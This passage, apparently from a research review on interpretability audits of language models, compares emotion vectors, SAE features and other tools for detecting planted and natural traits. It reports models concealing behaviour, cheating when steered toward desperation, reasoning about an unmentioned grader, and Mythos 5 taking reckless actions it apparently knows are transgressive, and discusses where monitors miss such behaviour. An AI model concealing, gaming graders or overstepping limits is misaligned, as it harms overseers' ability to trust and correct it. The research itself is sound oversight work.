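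Peiris asks whether emotion vectors and SAE features would flag the same episodes. The emotion vectors may represent states that drive behaviour, or the model may represent situations, such as having few options left, and the vectors may capture only the part of a situation that people describe in emotional language. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment while the SAE features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic could run this comparison on episodes it has already recorded.

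The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because emotion vectors could be active during concealment without causing it. Peiris also cites an experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. This is weaker evidence against the emotional account than Peiris suggests, because a representation can change a decision without changing the writing style.

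Anthropic researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned, according to Bazzani and Mossing. In its assessment of the later Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate it is aware they are transgressive. These cases have no planted answer to check against, so confidence in the findings depends partly on how well the tools perform in auditing games.

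### What planted behaviours cannot show

A planted trait may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Steering with that difference produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. An agent given these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each, compared with 39% for an agent that could only ask the models questions, in up to 50 exchanges.

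The traces shrank sharply when the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten in the training data, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Methods that work on narrowly trained models, including Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning, may therefore not work on traits that a model acquires from varied data.

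In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often the quirk appeared. How easily internal tools could detect it still varied widely. Quirks acquired during an ordinary stage of post-training were often among the hardest to detect, and those learned from another model's answers were usually harder still. The other methods had no consistent ranking across quirks and tools, so a tool's score in one test is weak evidence of how it will score in another.

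Some planted traits are also easy to find by asking the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found that success by questioning correlated at 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning stated the bias. *Pando* (2026) controlled for this by comparing models that explain themselves faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning matched or beat every internal tool. Internal access helped only when the tool isolated the features that decided the answer, which is also the aim of latent attribution.

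Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use, rather than planting traits, and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An agent then had to predict, from the original transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) did not improve its predictions for either model tested.

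According to the researchers, this is because a planted trait often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. With a natural behaviour, the cause and the effect are usually both visible in the transcript, but the auditor lacks the link between them. NLA descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

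The test excluded steering and patching because they would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. It therefore gives evidence against reading activations, but not against intervening on them. For instance, seeing a "danger" feature activate on a refused request adds little to what we can tell from the request itself.
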